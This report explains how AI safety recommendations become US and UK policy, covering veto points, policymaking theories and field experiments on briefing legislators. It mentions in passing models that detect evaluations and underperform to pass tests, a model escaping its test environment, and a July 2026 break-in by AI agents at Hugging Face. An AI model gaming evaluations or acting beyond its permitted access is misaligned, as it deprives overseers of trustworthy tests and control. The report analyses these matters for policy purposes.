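# What limits AI policymakers, and what makes safety recommendations usable to them

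## How a safety recommendation becomes government action

AI safety policy is the branch of public policy that deals with serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies publish many proposals, but governments adopt few. By June 2025, the US Congress had enacted no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, only narrower provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

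Some of the gap between safety recommendations and government action comes from disagreement about how large the risks are. But much of it comes from how government works: who holds which powers, who drafts the text, how many people can block it, and whether the tests a rule would rely on exist yet.

### Who decides, and with what powers

The strongest instrument is a law, which at the national level only Congress can pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a long process. A member of the House or Senate has to introduce the bill, typically after lawyers in the chamber's Legislative Counsel office have helped draft it in legal language. The bill then normally goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can look at, so the chair largely decides which ones get further action. A bill that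 the chair favours may get a hearing and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and on sending the bill to the full chamber.

After that, the majority party's leaders in the House choose which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate to force a final vote usually takes three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can still veto the bill, and Congress rarely gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override. Each of these steps is a veto point, where one person or group can stop a bill, so supporters have to get past all of them.

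Staffers do much of the work of turning a recommendation into government action. They are employees of a legislator or committee who read briefs, draft bills and advise on votes. Legislators can also act without passing a law, by holding hearings or writing letters. A legislator can send a letter without anyone else's vote, but the recipient doesn't have to act on it. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials to ask that the federal centre that tests AI models resume publishing its findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

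The president can act alone by issuing an executive order, which instructs federal agencies how to carry out policy but is not a statute. Sehgal (2026) explained in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the Vermont legislature's lawyers, that a later president acting alone can revoke such an order and that Congress can pass a law that contradicts it. On 20 January 2025, for example, President Trump rescinded the order on safe AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

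Trump signed his own order in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how far a president can get without Congress. The order invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary and there is no licensing. The order provided no new money and gave officials 60 days to decide which models it covered. They finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published it by 10 September.

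Agency officials write guidance, help set technical standards, run tests and use whatever powers older laws give them. The main federal office for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's tools as guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

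CAISI has the expertise to test AI models, but other offices in the Commerce Department have stronger powers. In 2026 the department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, found that CAISI's own tests seemed to have had little influence on the decision.

Legislators who cannot agree on a rule can sometimes agree to fund an office. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the testing centre into law and authorise money for it, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the states, governors sign or veto bills and direct state agencies. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

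In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the prime minister and other ministers sit in the legislature and normally lead its majority. Fewer people can therefore block a proposal the government wants than in the United States, and a proposal the government does not want has almost no chance. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that civil servants in parliamentary systems play a larger role in developing policy, whereas the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. A British researcher's most useful reader may well be an official preparing advice for a minister, while an American researcher may have to persuade both a committee staffer and an agency official, who answer to different people, possibly from different parties.

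Experts can also be closer to government decisions in the UK. The UK's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judged it the more influential of the two within its own government. This does not guarantee strict rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) places the UK between the more cautious European Union and a United States less willing to address the risks.

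### From an issue to a decision

James Newport, who ran a policy-writing competition for the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes the path inside a central government as eight stages in *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*:

1. Identification: someone notices a problem in the world.
2. Oxygen: researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it through reports, press releases and round tables.
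3. Monitoring: officials begin to follow it and discuss whether to take it higher.
4. Escalation: officials write to senior leaders about it.
5. Steer: a leader tells them to ignore it, keep watching, or come back with options.
6. Advice: officials set out specific options and recommend one.
7. Decision: the leader chooses.
8. Implementation: officials draft the law, build the case for spending, or open a consultation.

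Newport says most AI safety work stays at identification and oxygen. It describes a danger, ends with some high-level suggestions, and leaves the hard parts of carrying them out to someone else. The official who takes over may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to produce a recommendation. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it fits some prominent documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It was written to inform policymakers and, by design, makes no specific policy recommendations. That division of labour is reasonable if someone else then writes the policy options.

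The eight stages fit a ministry better than Congress, where the order can change. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" with no further direction. The steer then comes before anyone has done the monitoring or written any options. A staffer in that position needs a short list of things the boss could do. Another report arguing that AI is dangerous would not help much, since the boss already wants to act.

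### What safety researchers ask for

The same requests come up again and again:

- Evaluations before release: a developer would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.
- Incident reports: a developer would have to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong, for example when a model escapes its test environment.
- Outside audits: independent experts would check a company's safety claims against information that the company does not publish.
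- Licensing: a developer would need official permission to train or release certain models.
- Liability: people whom an AI system harms could more easily sue the company that built it.
- Security rules: developers would have to protect their models against theft and tampering.

A shortage of information underlies several of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they pick. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, asks governments for better transparency and reporting from frontier developers, partly because the researchers need the data for their work.

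Individual papers can be much more specific. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers test each model before and after adding safeguards, and disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. They argue that either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous knowledge, which becomes a serious concern if someone removes the safeguards. Testing only the unprotected model reveals little about what an ordinary user could get from it once the safeguards are in place.

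*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing whole companies, including their security practices and internal decision-making as well as their models. It defines four levels of assurance, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. It recommends that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with the industry.

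### What makes a recommendation actionable

An actionable recommendation is one that a named decision-maker could carry out with the powers, money, knowledge and votes available. Brundage and colleagues recommend, among other steps, that "policymakers" set up a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, and that "policymakers" write audit requirements into government purchasing. Different policymakers would have to carry out these two steps. Congress created the financial body by statute, and an AI equivalent with the same authority would probably also need a statute, which could be blocked at many points in the legislative process. The executive branch can largely change purchasing terms by itself. A reader in government has to work out who can act before using either recommendation.

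Political, bureaucratic and technical limits can each stop a recommendation. A political limit is a lack of votes, allies or willingness among the people who would have to agree. A bureaucratic limit is a lack of staff, money, legal authority or time in the office that would have to do the work. A technical limit means that nobody yet knows how to measure or build what the rule calls for. A single recommendation, such as "require independent testing of frontier models," can run into all three.

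The main political obstacle is the word "require". In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something very close to this sentence: federal standards for frontier models, continuous testing by government and third parties, and independent audits. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described the obstacles. The White House and some Republicans in Congress preferred voluntary standards. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on his own AI bill, and Cantwell was not involved in negotiating it. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, but also wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell's framework had no bill text yet, and a committee aide said the penalties would have to be worked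 out in negotiation. Both parties had some interest in outside testing, but there was no agreed text that 60 senators could vote for.

If a testing law gets enough votes to pass, someone still has to do the testing, or at least decide who is qualified to do it. The obvious candidate is CAISSI, which gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and which had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer pointed out that no one in the federal government or the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Private testers could do much of the work, but Brundage and colleagues found that most of them get only the access that any customer has, that the rest work under one-off confidential contracts, and that they depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for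 funding. A law requiring independent testing would change none of this unless it also settled who accredits the testers, who pays them and what a company must let them see.

Even if an agency has ample funding and full legal access, its tests may not show what the law assumes they show. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real deployment, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, so a dangerous model could pass. Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, so even a competent auditor working with a willing company could not currently rule out serious deception.

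Easing one limit can make another worse. Making the tests voluntary, roughly as Trump's 2026 order did, removes much of the political resistance. But the Congressional Research Service warned that such a scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the problems. Writing a precise test into the statute gives officials something clear to enforce, but the test may be out of date by the time anyone has to pass it, because the best models improve from month to month and major legislation usually takes years.

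Asking for less helps with some of these problems. In his letter, Senator Budd asked only that a centre already running tests resume publishing the results. The centre had the staff and the reports, and publishing them required no new law and little new money. By the definition above, the request was about as actionable as a recommendation gets. In November, more than four months later, ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

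## What theories of policymaking say about the limits on decision-makers

Senator Budd's request needed no new law and hardly any money, but it still had not worked after four months. So even a feasible recommendation can fail. Political scientists have several theories about why officials follow some advice and not the rest. Most of these theories come from studies of other subjects, such as health, transport and fisheries, but researchers could test their predictions on AI policy.

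### Taking the first option that will do

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, started from the limits on what a person can know and work out. The economics of his time assumed that a decision-maker knows every option, can foresee the results of each and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people did this when a choice was at all complex.

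Herbert Simon suggested that people often go through the options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, which he called "satisficing". In one of his examples, someone selling a house has to answer each offer before the next one comes. If the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, an offer of $16,000 ends the search, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Simon thought the seller's standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Satisficing is part of what he called bounded rationality, meaning that people do reason about their choices, but within the limits of their information, time and ability to calculate.

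An official with 15 minutes to read a brief is in much the same position as the house seller. If Simon is right, an official choosing between two good enough proposals will usually pick the one they read first, even if the second is better. Later interviews with officials found evidence of bounded rationality, but interviews can't isolate the effect of order. A researcher could test it by giving staffers the same options in random order. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options, though an adviser can sometimes set it.

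Officials who share a goal may still judge a proposal differently. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a 1930s study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which were run jointly by the school board and the public works department. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but kept fighting over whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising play. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar would achieve on either, so each manager relied on a more immediate goal. One saw a playground as green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where adults could guide children's play. Nobody can measure how much a given AI safety rule lowers the risk of a catastrophe either, so an export-control official and a consumer-protection lawyer may both want safe AI and still disagree about a proposal.

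### When a problem, a proposal and politics meet

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon examined why some subjects get the government's attention and others don't. He drew on 247 interviews, held over four years, with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He described three mostly separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

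A policy window opens when the three streams can come together. Policy entrepreneurs, who put time and money into a particular proposal, often bring them together. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that these entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

The solution therefore often exists before officials take up the problem, which reverses the order in Newport's eight stages. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows for major change close before anybody uses them. A researcher who starts drafting after an incident is probably too late.

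Someone could test Kingdon's account on AI by collecting incidents of similar severity and checking which ones led to new rules. If the account is right, new rules should follow more often where a worked-out proposal already existed and the people in power were willing to act. If governments adopted rules just as often without a ready proposal, that would be evidence against the theory.

Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda, which they can do without any law following. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as adopted only once policymakers have chosen it over competing ideas and made it formal policy. Senator Cantwell's framework for testing frontier models had reached the agenda by October 2026, but it had no bill text to adopt.

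### Disasters as openings

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied one way that windows open. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, to a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

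Birkland found that damage alone did not explain how policymakers responded to earthquakes and hurricanes. Scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes had organised and used each disaster to press for better preparation. No comparable group pressed for hurricane preparation, and Congress mostly discussed relief. This suggests that the response to an AI incident will depend heavily on whether an organised group has a proposal ready. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, which Birkland co-wrote with Petridou, Sparf and others, also treats policy entrepreneurs as essential to joining the streams of problems, policies and politics.

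Mengesha (2026) reports in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many AI researchers expect strict and costly rules to become politically possible only after something goes wrong. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an obvious candidate. Mengesha thinks relying on incidents is dangerous because AI incidents may become more severe and leave less time to respond, whereas nuclear safety and pandemic planning improved over decades of practice. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in particular emergencies.

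Some AI harms would probably never produce a focusing event. Mengesha mentions psychological harm that builds gradually in vulnerable users. People don't all learn of it at once, so on Birkland's account it should get less attention than a dramatic break-in, even if it hurts more people.

### How many people have to agree

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. (A veto point is a step in the process, not a person.) He argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart. Britain has one veto player when a single party holds a majority, while the United States has several, including the president and both chambers of Congress.

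A long series of veto points can make a bill unlikely to pass even if it is likely to clear each one. For illustration, suppose a bill must clear six independent steps, with a 70% chance at each. Its chance of clearing all six is 0.7^6, or about 12%. If supporters put all their effort into one committee chair and raise the chance at that step to 90%, the total rises only to about 15%. Raising all six steps to 90% would bring it to about 53%.

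The assumption of independence is unrealistic because the same party leaders, lobbyists and public mood affect several steps. A bill that does well at one step will tend to do well at the next, so 12% is probably too low. Suppose half of all bills have the leadership's support and a 95% chance of passing each step, while the other half have a 45% chance. The average chance at each step is still 70%, but about 37% of bills pass every step. The estimate can also be too high if the concessions that win over one chamber lose votes in the other.

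Working on only one step looks no better when success at one step is linked to success at the others. If exactly the same bills succeeded at every step, the total chance of success would be 70%, and raising one step to 90% would add nothing, because the extra bills that passed that step would fail at the other five.

Tsebelis's own argument depends on what the players want, which the arithmetic leaves out. In another example with invented numbers, strictness runs from 0 (no protection) to 10 (very strict rules), and each player accepts any change that brings policy closer to the point that player prefers.

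| Player's preferred point | Changes the player accepts if the status quo is 2 | Changes the player accepts if the status quo is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| 8 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

With the status quo at 2, the players at 3 and 8 can agree on anything between 2 and 4. Adding the player at 5 makes no difference, because that player would accept all of those changes. Adding the player at 1, who wants looser rules, leaves nothing that everyone prefers to the status quo. One more veto player should therefore matter only if that player's views lie outside the range of the others'. Comparing how similar AI proposals fare in legislatures with different numbers of veto players and different distances between them could test this prediction.

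An incident can change the result without changing what anyone wants. Suppose it shows that the existing rules, which seemed to give protection at level 2, give none. The status quo is now 0, and all four players would accept a change to somewhere between 0 and 2. A law becomes possible, but a weak one, because the most reluctant player limits how strong it can be.

Tsebelis also argued that policy is harder to change when a chamber's members are united than when they are divided, since a divided chamber has more possible majorities. That holds when a simple majority decides, but he later found in *Veto Players* (2002) that the effect reverses when a proposal needs a supermajority, as most bills in the US Senate do.

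### Researchers and officials

Nathan Caplan, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues interviewed about 200 senior officials in the US executive branch in the 1970s. His "two communities" theory holds that researchers and officials have different values, rewards and language, and that these differences explain much of why officials don't use research. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions, describes similar differences over what counts as reliable evidence and how to express uncertainty.

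If Caplan was right, officials should make more use of a study whose authors worked with them throughout than of an equally good study they received only once it was finished. Better methods alone should make little difference. But the division into two communities is too simple. The Milwaukee managers both worked in local government and still could not agree on what a playground was for. Jade Leung, who works for both the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister, belongs to both communities.

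Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, thought that research more often influences officials by gradually changing which problems they notice and how they think about them, a process she called "enlightenment". They may not remember where an idea came from, and they rarely act directly on a study's findings, which is the kind of use people had been looking for. Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas also asked 155 mental health decision-makers to judge real studies, and found that a study could seem useful even when it challenged existing policy.

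If Weiss is right, AI safety vocabulary should appear in hearings and bills earlier and more often than any particular recommendation becomes law. Researchers could check this in hearing transcripts and bill texts. President Trump's 2026 order, which adopted the idea of early testing but not the requirement, is consistent with this. Weiss also warned that weak and outdated findings spread in the same way as sound ones because nobody screens them. This is a particular worry for AI, where a finding about last year's models may no longer hold by the time officials have absorbed it.

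Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked what makes scientific information usable. They studied water management, farming, fisheries and forecasts of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific that affects weather around the world. They concluded that the intended users have to see information as having three qualities:

- Salience: it bears on a choice they face, and arrives in time.
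- Credibility: it meets scientific standards. People who can't judge the science often go by who produced it.
- Legitimacy: the process that produced it was fair and took account of their interests.

People may ignore work that falls short on any one of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, failed on salience, because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its scientists asked. A rainfall forecast can fail in the same way if it tells farmers how much rain will fall but not when. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faced doubts about its legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists took part.

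More peer review should therefore do little for a report that officials already trust but find irrelevant. Improving one quality can also damage another. If a safety researcher lets a committee's staff help choose the questions, the report will probably be more relevant to them, but the other party may then see its answers as political.

Cash and colleagues wrote that they meant to argue that minimum levels exist, not to specify them. This makes the theory hard to refute, because after any failure a critic can blame whichever quality looks weakest. A fair test would have officials rate reports on all three qualities before anyone knew which reports would influence policy.

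### Choosing the policy area

AI touches so many subjects that its supporters and opponents have some choice about which existing debate to join. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy subsystem gives it the best political chances. A policy subsystem is an established area such as insurance, education or criminal justice, with its own interest groups, usual ways of describing problems and favoured remedies.

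Subsystem shopping differs from venue shopping, which means choosing the institution that will decide, for example by taking a proposal from Congress to a state legislature. An example of subsystem shopping comes from Colorado, where presenting a limit on facial recognition as a matter for schools as well as the police helped to win some Republican votes.

If Jacobson and colleagues are right, the same rule will win more support from both parties when its sponsors attach it to an issue on which the parties haven't taken fixed opposing positions. A survey could test this by showing legislators the same provisions with different descriptions. The existing case studies are weaker evidence. They cover four areas of state legislation from 2019 to 2022, all of which ended in enacted laws, so they can't show how often the tactic fails. Jacobson and colleagues also think opportunities to use it are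 shrinking as the parties settle on positions and AI developers lobby more effectively.

The tactic may not help frontier AI bills much. A rule on hiring software fits easily into employment law, but it doesn't address the risk that a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

### Where the theories conflict and what they cannot predict

Kingdon and Tsebelis disagree about how an incident affects policy. For Kingdon, attention matters in its own right, so the same politicians may pass a proposal in March that they ignored in January. Tsebelis would expect no change unless the incident altered what the veto players wanted or made the status quo worse for them. Testing these explanations against each other would require knowing the players' positions before and after the incident. Votes and speeches are only a rough guide to those positions, because a politician may support a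 bill in public while hoping that it fails in committee.

Weiss and Cash disagree about what makes a report good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no specific policy recommendations. It is weak on salience by Cash's test for an official who must choose between options this week, but it could still succeed by Weiss's test if officials describe the risks in its terms some years later.

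None of the theories predicts when a law will pass. Kingdon's windows often open without warning, and Weiss didn't estimate how fast ideas spread. Tsebelis described how much room there is for change, but not whether anyone will use it. The theories don't quantify effects either. Simon's argument implies that arriving first helps, but he didn't estimate how much, which an adviser would need to know when deciding whether to rush out a rough draft.

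Critics object most strongly to multiple streams theory. After a law passes, one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and call the moment a policy window. If the law fails, one can say the window was never open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis), which defends the theory, reports a related complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. It counts 334 articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022. An article could qualify by using the theory to describe a single case, so the count shows the theory's popularity but is little evidence of whether it is right.

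Their remedy is for researchers to share definitions and hypotheses and test them systematically. This would answer the criticism only if researchers also fixed their definitions before they knew the outcome. For AI, someone could define now what counts as a policy window, list the bills that are ready and the politicians willing to support them, and publish a forecast before the next serious incident.

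## Field experiments on what gets policymakers to use research

Field experiments address narrower questions than forecasts about the next AI incident, but they produce results sooner, since such a forecast could take years to check. Researchers randomly choose which officials get a message, or which version they get, and then compare what the groups do. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a large difference between them probably comes from the message.

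Researchers have used field experiments to measure outcomes ranging from clicks on a link to changes in how a city collects its taxes. A message that gets a policymaker to click may have no effect on how they vote, so it matters how close each experiment's outcome was to a policy decision.

### Emails about AI

The main experiment on AI is Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. The two Purdue University political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three types had two versions, one framed around economic and technological competition and the other around ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams,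 whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and the other was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that the two worked equally well. This surprised them because many efforts to improve AI policy focus on giving officials more technical expertise.

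These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the control email, about 64 would respond to expert information and 67 to a story, so most offices would not respond whichever email they received.

Legislators engaged as much with the ethical framing as with the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff say this was true regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. This is a problem for anyone trying to inform legislators by email, since the legislatures that most need outside information are the least likely to open it. Engagement was also higher in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Staff sizes and AI laws were not randomly assigned, however, so something else about those states may explain the differences.

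The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI was then a new subject for most state legislators, and the email may have been the first they had received about it. AI bills are now common in state legislatures, and an email about AI has far more competition for legislators' attention. Legislators may also no longer respond equally to the two framings if the parties have since settled on different ways of talking about AI.

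A click is also weak evidence that the reader agreed. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A vivid story about an AI system doing harm might get a staffer to open the fact sheet but make the legislator less willing to vote for the bill.

Schiff and Schiff have not published a repeat of the experiment, judging by the journal articles listed in Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Their later work with Jacobson includes a survey of 129 state legislators. Evidence on what happens after the click has to come from experiments on other subjects.

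### Who gives the briefing

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether policy research changes which bills legislators support. In a state legislature, a staffer of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, gave legislators private briefings. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he held these meetings in person with about 75 legislators and had briefings ready on 16 bills. Each legislator heard about a random selection of the bills, so Zelizer could compare a legislator's support for those bills with the same legislator's support for the rest.

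Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill, or publicly sign on as a supporter, after a briefing on it. That was an increase of about 5 percentage points, because fewer than one legislator in ten cosponsored a typical veterans' bill. One briefing criticized a bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This makes it harder to argue that the meetings worked only as friendly reminders.

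Zelizer also found that the briefings made legislators who were already inclined to support a bill more likely to do so, but did not convince those inclined against it.

The effect of a briefing seems to depend on who delivers it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) went back to a southern legislature and had two people deliver the same information on veterans' bills to different legislators. One was a caucus staffer, and the other was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned for veterans. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after a correction for differences between the bills each group of legislators happened to hear about. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect. Lack of access was not the reason, since he knew many of the legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

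Camp and colleagues think legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment had only one staffer and one campaigner, and one of them may have been better at explaining bills.

Their other three experiments were in a northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. In two, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to post support on Twitter for two education programmes, and also sent a randomly chosen group of them a one-page research report. The report made no difference, although the request itself may have. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed legislators about student aid, and nobody in either group posted anything. That result is hard to learn from, because the email may have been unpersuasive, or legislators might have ignored the request whatever came with it.

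Camp and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on lobbying. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by talking to their staffers over dinner, but not in the capitol building.

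A safety researcher who asks an office to support a recommendation is more like the veterans' campaigner than the caucus staffer. If Camp and colleagues are right, the same findings would have more effect if they came from a committee's own staff or a legislature's research service. The researcher would then have to persuade those staff first and accept that they may present the findings differently.

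### Putting researchers in touch with lawmakers

Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and their colleagues tried another way around the problem of trust, starting with what congressional offices wanted to know. Their 2019 trial, described in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, involved 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers who worked on children and families. In the treatment group, a trained go-between asked each office about its goals, then found researchers with the right expertise and arranged meetings. The researchers answered questions, wrote short briefs and sometimes commented on draft bills, but did not lobby. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials.

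After about six months, staffers in the treatment group valued research for understanding issues 7% more highly than the control group did. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued it for directly making policy or for defending positions they already held. Using research to understand issues fits what Carol Weiss called enlightenment, although she had a longer period than six months in mind.

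Crowley and colleagues also read the 405 bills on children and families that the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began, and found language about research in 108 of them. The share of offices introducing at least one bill with such language was 23% higher in the treatment group. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed what the bills contained.

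However, a bill counted as using "language about research" if it cited a study's results or called for a new study. Calling for a study is one of the easiest things a legislator can do, and sometimes a way to put off a decision, so the 23% shouldn't be read as an increase in bills that followed the evidence.

The number of offices also limits what a trial can detect. If researchers split 96 offices evenly, and half of each group would normally take some step such as cosponsoring a bill, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points. A trial of this size would probably miss the effect of an AI briefing that persuaded one office in ten, even though that effect would be very valuable to the briefing's sponsors.

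State legislatures allow larger samples. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to get emails from researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 1,016 others to a control group. The treatment group got up to 75 short emails over about a year. Each was sent under a researcher's name, so that the legislator could reply, and linked to a fact sheet of a page or two on a subject legislative staff had already been asking about. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

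Legislators in the treatment group published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67%. Posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%, which suggests the emails did not simply make legislators keener on science. Scott and colleagues counted words and phrases, so a post could count even if it got the science wrong.

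Bills that mention research seem to go further. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that juvenile justice bills that named a scientific study design were 65% more likely to get out of committee. But nobody assigned the research language to bills at random, and sponsors with more staff may both cite more studies and be better at getting bills through committee.

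### From a finding to a changed policy

The clearest experimental evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They invited 881 of the study's 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what several randomised trials had found about such letters, showed an example and handed out a short brief.

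The researchers then phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using tax reminder letters. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Staff in the tax departments, who had not been at the convention, also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, so the information had spread beyond the people who attended.

Only 38% of the invited mayors came to the session. The 10-point effect is an estimate for those who attended, and the average effect across all invited mayors is about 4 points. The 10-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21.

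Hjort and colleagues say they can't tell whether the evidence itself influenced the mayors. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters exist, and a plain recommendation from the same people might have had the same effect. An extra group of mayors who got the recommendation without the studies would have settled this.

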